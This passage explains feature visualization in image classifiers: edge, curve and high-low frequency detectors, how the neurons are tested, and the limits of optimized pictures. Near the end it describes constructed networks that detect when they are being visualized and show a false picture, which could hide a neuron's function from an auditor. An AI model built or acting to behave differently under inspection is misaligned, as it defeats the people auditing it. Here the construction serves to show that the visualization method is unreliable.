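max(0, w · x) + max(0, −w · x) = |w · x|

For the 3 × 3 filter, this sum is 3 for a vertical edge that is bright on the right, 3 for one that is bright on the left, and 0 for an even patch or a horizontal edge. Neither first-layer neuron alone can respond to both vertical edges.

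The sum still falls to zero for stripes in some positions. If a striped pattern has phase ψ and the filter has phase 0°, the filter's total is roughly proportional to cos ψ and the sum to |cos ψ|, which is zero when the stripes are a quarter of a wavelength out of place. Adding a second pair of filters, with phases of 90° and 270°, gives |cos ψ| + |sin ψ|. This never falls below 71% of its maximum, so the neuron responds to the stripes in any position. Max pooling between the two layers also makes the neuron more tolerant of shifts, because a small shift of an edge often leaves the largest activation in the window unchanged.

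Among images x of a given length, both w and −w maximize |w · x|, but a picture can show only one of them. That picture would look the same as that of a plain Gabor filter.

Starting the search for a neuron's preferred image from different random noise does not reliably reveal the neuron's tolerance when one of its many good images is slightly better than the rest. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a simulated neuron that added up Gabor filters of many phases. The neuron's response stayed above 80% of its maximum whatever the phase of the stripes, but one phase was slightly better than the others, and four out of six searches from random noise ended at that phase.

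To fix this, they searched for a set of images at once. The objective rewards images that activate the neuron strongly, uses a learned prior to keep them somewhat natural, and adds a bonus for the smallest distance between any two images in the set. Maximizing the smallest distance spreads six images evenly over all the phases of the simulated neuron. Maximizing the average distance would work less well, because the average is highest when three images have one phase and three have the opposite phase.

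Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-19, in which conv3_1 is the fifth convolutional layer. For each of that layer's 256 neurons, they could at least double the smallest distance between images while losing no more than 10% of the activation, and for some neurons they could increase it up to a hundredfold. Neurons in a copy of the network with random weights were much less tolerant, so training produced most of the effect. Neurons in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, another classifier trained on the same photographs, were far less tolerant to phase. The amount of information missing from a single picture of a neuron therefore varies between networks, even in early layers.

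A picture made to activate a whole channel cannot show whether the neuron at one position still responds when its preferred pattern shifts, so Cadena and colleagues used images the size of one neuron's receptive field.

Many neurons in conv2d1 have a clear description, such as "complex Gabor", but some do not. Olah and colleagues could not place neuron 44 in any family. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer, a second network trained to represent the layer's activations with a few active features from a large learned set. The autoencoder split neuron 44 into separate features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A neuron can thus have mixed meanings only two layers from the pixels.

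### Simple and complex cells

The names "complex Gabor" and "Gabor filter" in this context come from research on the visual cortex. For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in anaesthetized cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex.

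A simple cell has separate regions where light excites it and regions where light inhibits it, with straight, parallel boundaries between them. Light over the whole receptive field has little or no effect because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict a simple cell's response to a new shape from a map of its regions, much as one can predict a first-layer neuron's activation from its weights. Of the 116 simple cells they mapped in detail, only 17 had a single excitatory region beside a single inhibitory one, the arrangement suited to detecting an edge. The others had a central strip with regions of the opposite type on both sides, which is closer to a Gabor filter with a phase near 0° or 180°. Rotating a line of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from the cell's preferred orientation usually weakened the response greatly.

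Maps made with small spots of light did not predict the responses of complex cells. Many of these cells responded to a slit of light at the right orientation almost anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell combines simple cells that prefer the same orientation at different positions. A later account, the energy model, squares and adds the outputs of two Gabor filters with phases 90 degrees apart. Since cos²ψ + sin²ψ = 1, the result does not depend on the phase of the stripes. Complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 approximate this using ReLUs instead of squares.

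The early layers of image classifiers only partly resemble the brain's visual system. In the brain, cells with circular receptive fields, excited in the centre and inhibited around it or the reverse, come before the cells that prefer an orientation. Image classifiers usually go straight from pixels to oriented filters. Harris and colleagues found a more brain-like organization when they gave a network a bottleneck, a second layer with few channels. Almost all neurons in that layer became opponent in both space and colour, and neurons in the following layer became non-opponent. Responses to strong contrast also differ. The output of a ReLU neuron keeps rising in proportion to its input, while a cortical cell's response levels off. Mély and Serre model this levelling off by dividing each cell's response by the activity of a group of other cells.

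### Why so many networks learn them

The same filters appear in networks with very different designs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) identifies Gabor-like edge detectors among the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes work that sorted millions of filters from networks in which each filter covers a single channel. The filters fell into a few classes that resemble a Gaussian blur and its derivatives. The 3 × 3 edge filter is a rough first derivative. These classes also appear in later layers of those networks.

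*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) presents evidence against the idea that networks learn edge detectors because they need edges to label photographs. Chowers and Weiss measured how sensitive the whole first layer is to patterns of each fineness. Networks trained from different random starting points had nearly identical sensitivity profiles, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and were most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness. Networks trained on random labels had almost the same profile as those trained on true labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deep networks still performed about as well, because later layers compensated.

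Their explanation is that gradient descent picks up the statistics of the images. For a simplified network without ReLUs, they derived the sensitivity eᵢ to each pattern i after t training steps. Leaving out a small random term, it is

eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is now the strength of pattern i in the training patches. For strong patterns, which in photographs are the broad ones, the bracket soon reaches 1 and the sensitivity is close to 1/λᵢ, so the strongest patterns get the least weight. For weak patterns, the fine ones, the sensitivity is still about ηtλᵢ, which is also small. The peak lies in between. The formula also fitted ordinary networks with ReLUs well.

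This explains how fine the stripes are but not their shape. Chowers and Weiss's measure does not change if the filters are mixed in a way that preserves their combined sensitivity, and none of the resulting filters has to be a Gabor filter.

Work on the coding of images comes closer to explaining the shape. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, and first filtered the photographs to even out the strength of broad and fine patterns. A program then learned 192 small patterns dᵢ that could be added together, in amounts aᵢ, to rebuild each patch I. It minimized

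E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢdᵢ)² + β Σ log(1 + (aᵢ/s)²)

The first sum runs over pixels and measures the error in the rebuilt patch. The second, in which β and s are fixed constants, is a penalty that is lower when a few amounts are large and the rest are near zero than when many are moderate. The training used no labels. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 patterns were confined to a small area, had an orientation and covered a limited range of spatial frequencies, like the receptive fields of simple cells. The patterns were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

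The likely reason is that photographs are full of edges, and a single oriented pattern can represent an edge that would otherwise take many broad waves. Principal components analysis also finds efficient patterns, but it does not favor describing each patch with only a few strongly weighted ones, and it produced patterns spread over the whole patch. The sparse coding result makes the Gabor filters in image classifiers less surprising, but it does not prove that they arise in the same way, because classifier training has no explicit term for sparseness.

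First-layer edge detectors are not universal, because the filters depend on the images and the task. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained to tell natural colour photographs from artificially coloured ones. Nearly all its first-layer filters are sensitive to colour and have no visible orientation. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels across. Their first layers had patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. On a score for how Gabor-like the filters were, networks trained with backpropagation averaged 1.99 and networks with random weights averaged 1.73, both with standard deviations of about 0.5.

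## Textures, curves and boundaries in the next layers

In 2017, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* described the mixed3a pictures as textures and the mixed3b pictures as more complex textures that were "still very local". In 2020, Olah and colleagues' survey of the early layers sorted the same neurons into families such as curve, fur and boundary detectors. Dynamically Typed counts more than a dozen families in mixed3b alone. The survey used photographs and weights as well as optimized pictures, which probably explains much of the difference.

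### From line segments to small heads

A conv2d2 neuron takes input from a 3 × 3 block of positions, so unlike a conv2d1 neuron, it can respond to a particular arrangement of neighbouring edges. About a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons respond to one longer line instead of a striped patch. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one responds to a very small circle. In the optimized pictures, the tiny curves are chains of short Gabor segments. These neurons still fire moderately when only part of their shape is present. Many of the remaining neurons respond to colour or texture, such as hatching, fine or coarse patterns, or a spot of one colour surrounded by its opposite.

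The variety of detectors grows in mixed3a, which has larger curve detectors, triangle detectors, and detectors for small circles and eyes that combine the curves and circles of conv2d2. At this scale an eye is little more than a dark disc with a ring around it, so circle detectors and eye detectors differ little. Some neurons also respond to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights of the black-and-white detector are negative and connect it to colour detectors, so each colour detector that fires lowers its total input, and it fires when none of them does.

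Neurons in mixed3b respond to a region up to 91 pixels wide, about 40% of the width of the image. Some respond to shapes made of curves, including circles, spirals, S-shapes and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out. Others respond to fur that parts in a certain direction, like hair on a head, and a few are crude detectors for very small heads. Boundary detectors look like edge detectors in their pictures, but they combine edges with changes of colour and texture to detect where one object ends and another begins. Most of them respond in much the same way if the colours or textures on the two sides are swapped.

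| Layer | Neurons | Families with a known count | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 48), very small circle (1) | Tiny curves, corners, diverging lines, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency (15), black-and-white against colour (9) | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, textures |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curve-related shapes (30), of which 10 are plain curve detectors | Boundaries, fur, small heads, colour spots with a contrasting surround |

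Many neurons in mixed3b fit none of these descriptions. They seem partway towards detecting some part of an animal's body but still respond to many other things, and Olah and colleagues found them difficult to describe.

### How much of the sorting is judgement

Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. In InceptionV1, people rather than a program decided which neurons belonged together, and they used the pictures mainly as labels. Olah and colleagues compare a neuron's picture to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number but does not describe everything the variable does.

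An automatic method can do worse, at least in these layers. In mixed3b, Network Dissection weakly matched many apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors to whole objects, which neurons so early in the network are unlikely to detect. Its best match for neuron 372 was "cat", but judging by the neuron's photographs, it responds to whiskers that point left.

People can also misjudge what a neuron detects, or describe it incompletely. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, at first seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues regard it as a detector of tilted circles. Neuron 376 in mixed3b is correctly classed as a boundary detector, but that label leaves out that, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, it responds more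 when one side of the boundary is fur.

Some evidence that the families are more than a convenience comes from where their members are. Within an Inception module, neurons with one size of filter have no access to the outputs of the others until the next layer. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 9 detectors of black-and-white against colour in mixed3a are among the 32 neurons with 5 × 5 filters. If the 9 were scattered at random over the 256 neurons, the chance of this would be

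(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 400 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are among the 96 with 5 × 5 filters, which is less likely still. People sorted the neurons by what they responded to, so a grouping with no basis in the network would be unlikely to line up with its wiring like this.

Filter size could explain part of the pattern, because larger filters suit larger curves. Voss and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at similar scales, but the 5 × 5 filters specialize in colour in one layer and curves in the other. The result is evidence only about the two families they counted, and it cannot show that each neuron is labelled correctly.

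### Testing the curve detectors

Ten neurons in mixed3b appear to detect curves, each at a different orientation. They respond most to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, so a receptive field 91 pixels across holds roughly a quarter of such a circle. Cammarata and colleagues studied them closely because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts that networks contain, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted existed. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons do detect curves. Most of the detailed tests used neuron 379.

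Optimizing images from noise to activate the neuron produced a curve every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. If the neuron had responded about equally to curves and to something else, such as fur, some images in the batch should have shown the other thing. The images also contained details the researchers had not been looking for: opposite colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines perpendicular to it, which they call "combing". They offer several possible explanations for combing but do not clearly favour one. Because optimization searches for the strongest response, this test could not rule out a second kind of image that activates the neuron only weakly.

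To cover weak responses, Cammarata sampled photographs from every level of neuron 379's activation and sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The labels separated clearly by activation. Strong activations came from good curves, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated from the neuron's preferred orientation. The lowest pre-ReLU values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. If many of the strongest photographs had contained no curve, that would have counted against the hypothesis that the neuron detects curves.

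The weak responses are the awkward part. The neuron rarely fires strongly, so of all the patches on which it fires at all, only a tiny share contain clear curves. Cammarata and colleagues argue that counting patches is the wrong measure and weight each activation by its size:

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

where p(a) is how often that activation occurs. As a made-up example, a neuron that outputs 1 on 10% of patches and 100 on 0.1% of them gets the same contribution, 0.1, from each. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output.

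That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. One explanation is labelling error, because after looking at hundreds of curves he started to see afterimages and could not tell whether a faint curve was real. The team therefore multiplied the activations in mixed3a by their weights to neuron 379 to get each earlier neuron's contribution, and made a picture from the result. Many of these pictures showed faint curves that he had missed. This suggests labelling error but is not independent evidence, because each picture is itself a feature visualization that combines earlier line and curve detectors, and it may show a cleaner curve than the photograph contains.

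**Drawn curves.** Line drawings can show curves without the clocks, wheels and plates found in photographs, and the researchers can set each curve's orientation and radius exactly. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average over the dataset, and the best ones matched the optimized pictures in orientation and curvature. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Plain drawings should not have activated the neurons so strongly if the neurons had depended on clock faces or a certain texture.

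The neurons respond similarly despite changes in colour and lighting, but in the drawings, changes to a curve's shape that a person could barely see sometimes moved their activation by several standard deviations.

**Angles.** Cammarata and colleagues tested whether curve detectors respond to any shape that contains a line at the right slant. They drew angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a point. The neurons responded partially when one of the lines ran along the preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. The strongest response rose with each step as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner. The neurons thus respond to parts of a curve, but a complete curve activates them most. They also respond to some straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. A straight edge can be thought of as a curve with an infinite radius.

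As a photograph was turned, one neuron's activation fell while its neighbour's rose, as expected if the ten neurons detect the same curve at different orientations. A neuron that responded to some texture common in curved objects might have kept firing at every angle.

However, the family covers orientations unevenly, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that combinations of neurons found by a sparse autoencoder fill several more. The neurons can still be called curve detectors, but the claim that the ten together span all orientations needs qualifying.

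The last three arguments use the network's connections. The weights leading into the curve detectors detect curves in a recognizable way, although many small weights remain unexplained. The neurons that receive the detectors' output respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand according to their understanding, and *Curve Circuits* reports that the resulting artificial neurons approximate the real ones across radii and orientations. If the researchers had seriously misread the weights, the artificial neurons would probably have behaved differently.

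Olah and colleagues accept that some rare second kind of image might still activate the neurons. The tests have different weaknesses, though. Drawings leave out the objects that accompany curves in photographs, but they cover only the shapes that someone thought to draw. An alternative explanation would have to account for all of these results and for the hand-built neurons.

The idea that these neurons detect curves came from the optimized picture. Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance and expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Hardly any other neurons in the survey were studied this closely, so a label that rests on an optimized picture and a few photographs is better treated as a good hypothesis. Such hypotheses tend to hold up in the early layers, but "triangle detector" deserves less confidence than "curve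 detector".

### Detectors that nobody expected

Curve detectors are easy to understand partly because people would have guessed that they exist, since neuroscientists had already found neurons in animals that respond to curves. This raises the concern that researchers find what they are looking for. High-low frequency detectors are a useful test of this concern, because nobody was looking for them.

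*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side of the receptive field and a coarse or smooth one on the other. "Frequency" here means how quickly brightness changes across the image, so fur in focus has a high frequency and a blurred lawn a low one. A plain edge detector can miss this kind of border. Suppose one side is uniform grey and the other has fine black and white stripes that average to the same grey. A person sees the border at once, but the two sides cancel in a broad edge filter, so its output is about zero.

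This is a strange claim to make about a neuron, and Schubert and colleagues raise the possibility that they are misreading the pictures. The optimized images for all of these detectors have a busy half and a smooth half, and adding a diversity term did not remove this division. Other patterns formed along the image borders, but these probably lie outside the region that affects the neuron much.

The photographs that most activate neuron 136 partly resolve the worry. Many show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. If they all did, "object in front of a background" would be just as good a label. But the neuron also fires for the text of a watermark, and where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so a change of frequency is enough even without an object's border. This check is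 weaker than the one for curves because it uses only the strongest examples, not photographs from the whole range of activations.

Schubert and colleagues then drew test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the border, and they also varied the ratio between the two frequencies to guard against a result that held only for one pair of patterns. Each of the fifteen neurons responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle.

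The busy half of the pictures is always green and magenta, but the microphone and the feathers do not need to be those colours to activate neuron 136. A reader with only the pictures could have wrongly concluded that the neurons detect green and magenta. The weights offer an explanation for the colours. These detectors take their high-frequency input from a group of conv2d2 neurons, some of which respond slightly to bright green and magenta. Optimization adds anything that raises the activation, however little, so this slight response fills half the picture.

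InceptionV1 seems to use high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the borders of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their connections to these detectors, and 8 of the top 20 take part in detecting boundaries. Similar detectors exist in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, so they are unlikely to be an accident of InceptionV1.

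### The same pattern in mice

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that some neuroscientists thought brains might contain high-low frequency detectors. They added that finding a feature first in artificial networks and later in animals would be extremely strong evidence that the two learn similar features.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in mice looking at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used the network to make 20 images per neuron that were as different from one another as possible while keeping each predicted response at or above 85% of the maximum. The next day they showed such images to the same mice. In the 500 neurons tested, the real responses averaged 75% of the response to the single best image.

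Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. The 20 images were nearly identical in one part and showed different pieces of a single texture in the other, as if the texture could shift without affecting the neuron. For about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part contained finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with stripes of different widths and orientations, and ran the images through the predictive network. Almost all the neurons (99.1%) responded most to an image that contained a border. The two sides of the border differed only in stripe width for 39% of neurons, only in stripe orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%.

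Ding and colleagues say that the two-part neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors. The match is not exact, since many of the mouse neurons also respond to borders between orientations. The researchers ran the stripe test on the predictive network, not on the animals. Still, they did not assume in their search that neurons would have two halves, and they arrived at much the same odd description as the group working on InceptionV1.

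### Rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies

Both of these families, like many others, consist of rotated copies of one detector. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to learn a copy for each position. It doesn't rotate its filters in the same way. Edges and outlines occur at all angles, so training has to produce a separate neuron for each angle.

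Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, collected examples of such copies. "Equivariance" means that transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the neurons:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is a patch of the image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the patch by 36 degrees would shift every activation one place along the list. Cammarata's study tested this equation with rotated photographs. It holds only roughly because of the gaps between the curve detectors.

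The copies take several forms:

- Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees, because a line turned upside down is the same line. Detectors for hatching repeat after 90 degrees.
- Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones usually in earlier layers.
- Neurons that respond to a coloured spot with a contrasting surround come in different hues.
- Colour-contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation. Swapping yellow and blue has the same effect on such a detector as turning it by 180 degrees.
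- Mirrored pairs, such as snouts that point left and right, become common in the middle layers, where rotated copies become rarer. Photographs often show dogs facing either way and seldom show them upside down, which is the likely reason.

This regularity reduces the work of interpretation. Once someone understands one curve detector thoroughly, they need only check that the other nine are rotated versions of it. The saving is larger for the connections. If ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 sets of weights to interpret, but if each connection depends only on the angle between the two curves, only ten sets are different and the other 90 are rotated copies. Olah and colleagues chose their clearest examples to show this, and real families have missing members and uneven spacing, so the supposed copies still need to be checked.

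Comparing neurons in a family also helps to catch errors. A picture of a single neuron may contain a stray colour or texture that comes from the optimization or from that neuron alone. If the neurons in a family share a shape that rotates from one to the next while the stray details vary, the shape is more likely to be what matters. This comparison would not have exposed the green and magenta in the high-low frequency detectors, however, because the whole family has those colours.

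To test whether the families were real, Olah and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond equally at all orientations. Its mixed3b layer contained counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors, which would have been unlikely if the people who sorted the neurons had imagined the families. These detectors formed even though the researchers had not tuned the network and its accuracy was very poor.

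## What the most activating image leaves out

The checks on the curve detectors took months because an optimized picture, taken alone, leaves most of a neuron's behaviour open. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A neuron is a function that assigns a number to every possible image.
2. Feature visualization finds one image for which that number is high.
3. Many different functions are high for the same image.
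4. The picture therefore does not settle the neuron's activation for any other image.

How much step 3 matters depends on what the researcher already knows. The picture of a first-layer neuron leaves little doubt about what the neuron computes, but one layer later, a complex Gabor detector can have the same picture as a plain Gabor filter. In deeper layers, researchers know less about the form of the function, and more functions fit each picture.

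### One picture, two filters

Take a made-up neuron that outputs the larger of two filter responses, or zero if both are negative:

f(x) = max(0, v · x, h · x)

Let v be the 3 × 3 vertical-edge filter from the earlier sections, rescaled to length 1.00, and let h be the same filter rotated by 90 degrees, with length 0.95. Among patches of length 1, v activates the neuron most, with an output of 1.00. The most activating image is therefore a plain vertical edge with no trace of h, even though a horizontal edge of the same strength gives an output of 0.95.

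Suppose vertical and horizontal contrast vary independently across patches, with the same bell-shaped spread around zero. Then h sets the output for 49.5% of the patches on which the neuron fires. It also sets about 37% of the outputs larger than three times that spread. A researcher who looked at the top few dozen photographs would probably notice the horizontal edges, but one who saw only the most activating image would call the neuron a vertical-edge detector.

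Repeating the search from different noise would help in this case. Each search climbs towards whichever filter responds more to its starting noise, so about half of them end at the horizontal edge. Between the two peaks the output drops to about 0.69, which stops a search on one peak from crossing to the other. Restarts work less well where there is no such drop, as with the simulated neuron that Cadena and colleagues studied.

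### Facets and the diversity term

*Feature Visualization* uses "facet" for one of the several kinds of image that activate a neuron. A neuron that recognizes dogs should respond to both a close-up of a face and a side view of a whole dog, which look quite different. Earlier attempts to show several facets relied on photographs. One group recorded a network's activations for the whole training set, sorted them into clusters and generated an image for the centre of each cluster. Another group started each search for an activating image from a different photograph, with limited success.

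Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimized several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different. Their measure of difference comes from software that copies the style of a painting onto a photograph. For each picture, the computer takes the activations aᵢ of every channel i in a layer and calculates a table called the Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(position) × aⱼ(position)

The sum runs over all positions in the grid. An entry is large when channels i and j fire strongly in the same places. The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of pictures p and q, with each table written out as one long list of numbers:

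C = − Σ (Gₚ · G_q) / (|Gₚ| |G_q|)

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and falls as they diverge. The search maximizes C together with the activations.

For example, in a layer with two channels and two positions, all four entries of G are 1 if both channels output 1 at the left position and 0 at the right. Moving the whole pattern to the right position leaves G unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the two pictures do not count as different. If one channel outputs 1 only on the left and the other only on the right, the entries for the mixed pairs become 0, and the similarity to the original picture falls to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of channels but not changes of position. The distance that Cadena and colleagues used compares activations position by position, so it counts a shifted copy as different.

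Neuron 143 in mixed4a shows why the extra pictures matter. A single search produced an image with eyes and edges that all curved downward, which looks like the top of a dog's head. "Dog-head detector" would have been a reasonable label for that image, but a wrong one. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

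The diversity term pushes the pictures to differ, which can add unrelated details such as eyes, so an eye in one picture is weak evidence that the neuron responds to eyes. The term can also divide a neuron's facets unnaturally. Neuron 9 in mixed5a responds to several kinds of balls, but its diverse pictures do not separate soccer balls cleanly from golf or tennis balls. Clustering photographs may divide them better. For the cat and car neuron, mixed4e 55, the term brought out things with no obvious connection.

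A single picture of what activates a neuron does not show which of its details the neuron needs. Cadena and colleagues found that neurons in the same early layer of VGG-19 tolerate very different changes. Neuron 13 in conv3_1 responds to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or direction of the lines. Neuron 22 responds to a circular shape that can vary in size and colour but has to be in the lower half of the receptive field. To separate the two types, the researchers optimized an image twice the width of the receptive field so that every crop from it would activate the neuron. This works for a texture but not for a shape that has to be in a certain place.

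### Moderate activations

Optimized pictures and top-ranked photographs both show the extreme end of a neuron's activation range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from that end. They set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and training error changed on each of 50,000 test photographs. They ranked the photographs by the channel's average activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether harmful or helpful, from the top down.

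| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

High activations contribute more than average ones, especially in the late layers, but the top 15 photographs account for only 0.25% of the effect. In the first layer, the top photographs' share of the effect is barely larger than their share of all the photographs. This is probably partly because the ranking is of whole photographs, and almost every photograph contains edges somewhere.

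A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds most to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Sled dogs may be the link, but a picture of a ski slope would not suggest dogs. Neuron 140 in the same group responds to birds at every activation level, though to different kinds of bird at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts fitted to all its activations, instead of by a single label.

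The problem seems to be smaller for simple features. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents a program that writes descriptions of neurons, and compares the descriptions with random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of photographs. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples often showed things only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours and other low-level concepts fit the wider samples better than descriptions of high-level ones. This is partly because a collection has only so many photographs of any one kind of object, so the wider samples for a neuron that detects it have to include other things. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) similarly objects that Network Dissection's cut-off at the top 0.5% gives only a partial view of what a neuron recognizes.

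### Inhibition and the limits of the response

An image optimized to maximize a neuron's activation shows what raises the activation but not what lowers it. Suppose one neuron outputs v · x and another outputs v · x − 2 max(0, h · x), each followed by a ReLU, where v and h are vertical and horizontal edge filters. The vertical edge is the best image for both, because it has no horizontal contrast. Adding an equally strong horizontal edge leaves the first neuron's output unchanged and reduces the second's to zero. A real example is the black-and-white detector in mixed3a, which colour detectors inhibit. Its colourless picture could equally come from a neuron that ignores colour.

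Researchers can also search for an image that makes the neuron's total before the ReLU as negative as possible. This adds the neuron's response to only one more image, and many different patterns may inhibit the neuron.

The best image also does not show how much an image can differ from it before the neuron stops firing. If one neuron's response is proportional to the cosine of the angle between patch and filter, and another's to the eighth power of that cosine, both respond most to the same patch. But the first neuron's response falls to half its maximum at 60 degrees, and the second's at 23.5 degrees.

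### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's picture without changing the neuron's behaviour on relevant test images. They built two networks to show that feature visualization is unreliable in this sense.

Their "fooling circuit" sits at the end of InceptionV1. Let F be the activation of the neuron for the label "feather" and D that of a neuron that responds to donuts. A small added network, E, looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. With k as a large constant, three further neurons compute:

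B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

If k = 100, F = 12 and D = 3, then for a photograph E = 1, so B = 0, C = 12 and A = F = 12. During a visualization, E = 0, so B = 3, C = 0 and A = D = 3. In photographs, neuron A therefore responds to feathers, but an optimization that starts from noise increases D and produces an image of a donut.

The trick needs a classifier E that can tell optimized images from photographs, which is easy because the two look different at every step of the search. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from searches in progress, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then added the circuit to every neuron in the last layer, so that visualizing each one produced the picture of a neuron 100 places away. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make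 a neuron's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter whose weights were a copy of the painting.

The other method needs no classifier. It works because optimized images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added extra filters to a layer of ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the filters stayed inactive for photographs. Optimizing an image eventually pushes the activation past the threshold set by this bias, and the extra filters then dominate the picture. All 512 neurons in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked in earlier layers and when the optimization started from a photograph.

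Nothing in ordinary training favors such circuits, and Geirhos and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. The practical worry is that a company could use one to hide a neuron's function from an outside auditor who trusts the pictures. An auditor who also read the weights would find E, and one who looked at photographs would see feathers instead of the donut in the picture. But other researchers have altered a network so that its top-ranked photographs mislead too.

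### How a network processes its own pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unmodified networks have a similar problem by comparing the activations that feature visualizations and photographs produce in the layers of InceptionV1. They visualized neurons in the final layer, where each neuron's label gives its correct meaning. They reasoned that if a visualization of the "cat" neuron explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

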